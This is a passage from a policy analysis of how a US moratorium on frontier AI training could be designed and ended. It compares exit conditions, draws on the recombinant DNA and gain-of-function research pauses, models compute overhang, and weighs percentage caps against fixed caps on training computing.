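| Fixed date | Training resumes | Companies can wait it out, whether or not safeguards are ready |
| Condition, such as a working regulator or a safety finding | The ban continues | Whoever controls the condition controls the length |
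| Vote to renew | Training resumes | Each vote brings another round of lobbying |
| Replacement by licensing | The ban continues until someone can issue licenses | A slow or hostile licensing office can prolong it |

Sanders's summary of his data center bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the 2023 open letter's six-month minimum and the 2025 statement's test of scientific consensus. The bill uses neither, and instead requires a later statute to end the moratorium.

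A fixed end date is the easiest for courts and companies to understand, but supporters have to win again to keep the law. The assault weapons ban expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program would end after seven years unless Congress extended it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025).

A renewal vote is a weak safeguard because Congress can extend a law only by passing another one. Congress could write a fast-track procedure into the moratorium so that a minority of senators couldn't block the vote with a filibuster, but the president could still veto the extension. With Trump in office, a moratorium that needed renewal would in practice end on its original expiry date.

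A safety finding is attractive in principle, and experts could make one about named risks, such as whether developers can stop a model from escaping a test environment. But few scientists would sign a statement that frontier training in general is safe, just as few would sign one about chemistry.

### The "fully staffed" condition

The Standard reports that the Sanders-Casar pause would end once a department is fully staffed and has its rules in place. That condition may never be met if courts read it literally. For example, a department with 2,000 posts that loses 8% of its staff a year and takes four months to replace each person has about 53 empty posts on any given day.

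Both parties could exploit the condition. The new Democratic majorities could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm a secretary or by leaving a few offices unfunded. If a secretary did take office, Trump could end it by having the department declare itself full and issue two pages of rules requiring developers to take reasonable care. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Under this condition, the parties would keep fighting over both after the law passed.

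Neither Sanders and Casar's one-page summary nor their press release names anyone to declare the condition met. Anyone who could face 20 years in prison under the law should be able to look up whether it is in force. Without an official declaration, a company caught training a large model could tell a jury that the pause had already ended, and prosecutors might have to prove how many positions were vacant on the day the run began.

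A drafter could combine a fixed date with an earlier exit:

> (a) Section 3 expires 12 months after it takes effect.
> (b) It expires sooner, 30 days after the Secretary certifies that every rule listed in section 9 is in force and that the Department has tested at least three frontier models under those rules.
> (c) Congress may extend section 3 once, by joint resolution, for up to six months.

Section 9 would list what the rules must contain, such as maximum test scores, security standards for weights and a deadline for deciding license applications. The list would make incomplete rules easier to challenge in court. Testing three models would show whether the rules worked on a real system, although a secretary who wanted to finish quickly could choose three easy ones. GAO could report on the tests before the Secretary certified them. It shouldn't make the decision itself, because the Supreme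 Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive power to an official it can remove, and Congress can remove the head of GAO.

Twelve months is a guess, but it is about twice the time the July text of the FRONTIER Act allows for writing its main rules. The lead over China and the greater risk of takings claims after a year are reasons to choose a shorter period. A new department that opened as slowly as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would need longer, which is another reason to give the first year's work to Commerce.

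If the rules weren't ready after 12 months, the ban would lapse with nothing to replace it, so a president who disliked regulation would only have to wait. The statute can prevent this by including basic fallback rules, such as advance notice and capability tests for every run above 10^25 operations, which would apply until the department replaced them. A developer would then gain much less by stalling the department's rules.

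### How two scientific moratoria ended

Biologists have stopped dangerous research before, and both of the best-known American cases ended with rules for the research rather than a permanent ban.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fear that altered bacteria could spread cancer genes or drug resistance | Bird flu altered to spread through the air, then accidents at federal laboratories |
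| What stopped | Two types of experiment | New federal funding for some work on flu, SARS and MERS |
| Length | 7 months, 1974–75 | 38 months, 2014–17 |
| Enforcement | Scientists' consent | Control of grants |
| Exit | A conference, then containment rules | Federal review of individual proposals |

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how a 1973 experiment that put frog genes into bacteria led to a pause in some research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. If bacteria could copy frog genes, they might also copy the genes of a cancer virus. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new kinds of drug resistance, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy.

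The letter also called for a meeting to assess the risks, so the pause included a plan for ending it from the start. Three working groups sorted experiments by hazard before the meeting opened in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. According to *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the meeting was particularly concerned with whether to end the pause. *Trust in Science* describes the result as a refined and partly lifted ban. Most work could resume with precautions, but the participants kept a few experiments off limits. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that they adopted the principle of matching the strength of the containment as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

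Sorting experiments by risk is a good model for lifting a training moratorium, which could end first for models trained on narrow scientific data and last for general models that write their own training code. But the sorting was also political. Yi reports that virologists heavily influenced one of the groups, and that a microbiologist in that group complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. AI companies would likewise try to write rules that were harder for their rivals to meet.

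Scientists mostly obeyed the pause, but it didn't stop them from preparing to make money. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique for two of its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race that followed to clone the insulin gene, a university laboratory in San Francisco broke the new safety rules. Yi finds little evidence that anyone was effectively regulating use of the technique.

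Gain-of-function experiments make a virus more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. In 2011 two laboratories altered bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. In response, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, but it lasted a year. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House halted new funding for gain-of-function work on flu, SARS and MERS until it had a policy for reviewing such experiments.

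The pause initially stopped about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let roughly half continue, including work on animal models for testing MERS treatments. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review risky proposals. Over the next five years the panel reviewed a handful of projects, didn't publish its members' names, and let some of the bird flu work resume. In May 2025 Trump again stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a new policy, along with a plan to cover research that the government doesn't pay for.

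Both pauses overran or needed further rules. The National Institutes of Health didn't issue its recombinant DNA guidelines until June 1976, 16 months after Asilomar, and in the meantime scientists followed the conference's provisional advice. Commercial laboratories would have less reason to follow such advice, so a training moratorium needs its fallback rules in the statute.

Neither case is good evidence that a training moratorium could be enforced. Berg relied on the goodwill of a small profession, and the White House relied on researchers' need for grants. Frontier laboratories compete with one another and pay for their own research, so a moratorium on them could rely on neither. Making it legally binding wouldn't be enough by itself. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty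 between states that took effect a month later. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program for years after joining it.

### What builds up during a ban

According to the overhang argument, companies would keep buying chips and finding better methods during a moratorium, then use them all at once when it ended. Society would face a sudden jump in capability instead of being able to adapt step by step. Lifland, who supports slowing down, adds that before the ban ended, China could steal the unused methods, or they could spread to other developers.

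Suppose that without a ban, a company's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and its methods improve 2.5-fold a year. Its effective compute then grows 2.6 × 2.5 = 6.5-fold a year, or about 42-fold in two years. The table shows what happens after a two-year ban, compared with the company's last training run before it. The final column shows how far behind the company would still be compared with having no ban, assuming ordinary growth resumes at once.

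| During the ban | Growth in computing | Improvement in methods | Jump at the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 6.8-fold | 6.3-fold | 42-fold | None |
| Methods slow to 1.5-fold a year | 6.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 15-fold | 7 months |
| Computing also slows, to 1.6-fold a year | 2.6-fold | 2.3-fold | 6-fold | 13 months |
| Computing stops growing, and methods slow to 1.5-fold a year | None | 2.3-fold | 2-fold | 19 months |

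The first row shows the critics' case, but even then the ban would allow two years to set up a regulator, improve security and study existing models. This case is also the least likely, because researchers discover some methods only through large runs, and investors would presumably buy fewer chips if companies couldn't train on them. But customers' demand for existing models could keep chip purchases high, so the second row is quite plausible. Gaining seven months would hardly justify a two-year ban that ended with a 15-fold jump.

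Lifting the ban gradually would reduce the jump. The limit could start at 10^25 operations and triple every six months, if the models trained at each step passed their tests. In the first row, the company would have enough chips for a run of 6.8 × 10^26 operations by the end of the ban, and that capacity would keep growing. The limit would take almost three and a half years to catch up, so a two-year moratorium would end up restricting training for more than five years. Starting the steps at 10^26, the size that companies had already reached, would shorten the catch-up to about a year and a half. The first new models would then have only about six times the effective compute of the old ones.

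Congress could limit hardware directly, as the last row shows, by capping each developer's chip purchases or allowing only inference chips. Either measure would make AI more expensive for ordinary users if demand kept rising, and would hurt chipmakers that had broken no law. Progress in methods is harder to slow, because restrictions on research raise free-speech problems. Limiting the computing that companies devote to research is more practical than restricting the research itself.

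### A slower pace instead of a stop

Dean and Larsen's plan would let companies keep training at a reduced rate. In their example, a company would cut training from 66% of its computing to 20% and devote 51% to serving customers. It would keep earning money and making some progress, and fewer unused chips and methods would build up that could suddenly be put to use.

A limit expressed as a percentage of a company's computing weakens as that computing grows. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, then after 15 months a 20% cap will allow more computing than 66% of the total would have at the start. Lifland's stricter example, a 10% cap, would reach the same point in about two years. A statute should instead cap the amount of computing, in H100-hours per month, and raise the cap on a schedule.

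Lifland distinguishes caps that always apply from those that depend on a condition, such as a company's results in a risk assessment. A conditional cap restrains a careless company without holding back a careful one. But it also leaves the regulator to judge which companies to restrain, and it could stop one laboratory for a week while its closest rival keeps training. A fixed cap treats all companies alike and is easier to write into law.

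IFP warns that "pacing" could mean many different policies and that slowing AI would delay its benefits. A slower pace would delay them less than a full stop would, but it is much harder to enforce. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they can't define capabilities research precisely. A prosecutor would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an experiment was capabilities research, but could far more easily prove that it exceeded 10^25 operations.

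Congress could therefore begin with a stop of up to a year, enforced by counting operations, and require companies to submit audited compute reports from the first day. Auditors would use that time to find out how accurately they can measure research computing. If they could measure it well, a cap on research computing could replace the stop, with fines rather than prison for exceeding it. If they couldn't, Congress could still raise the limit on training runs in steps.
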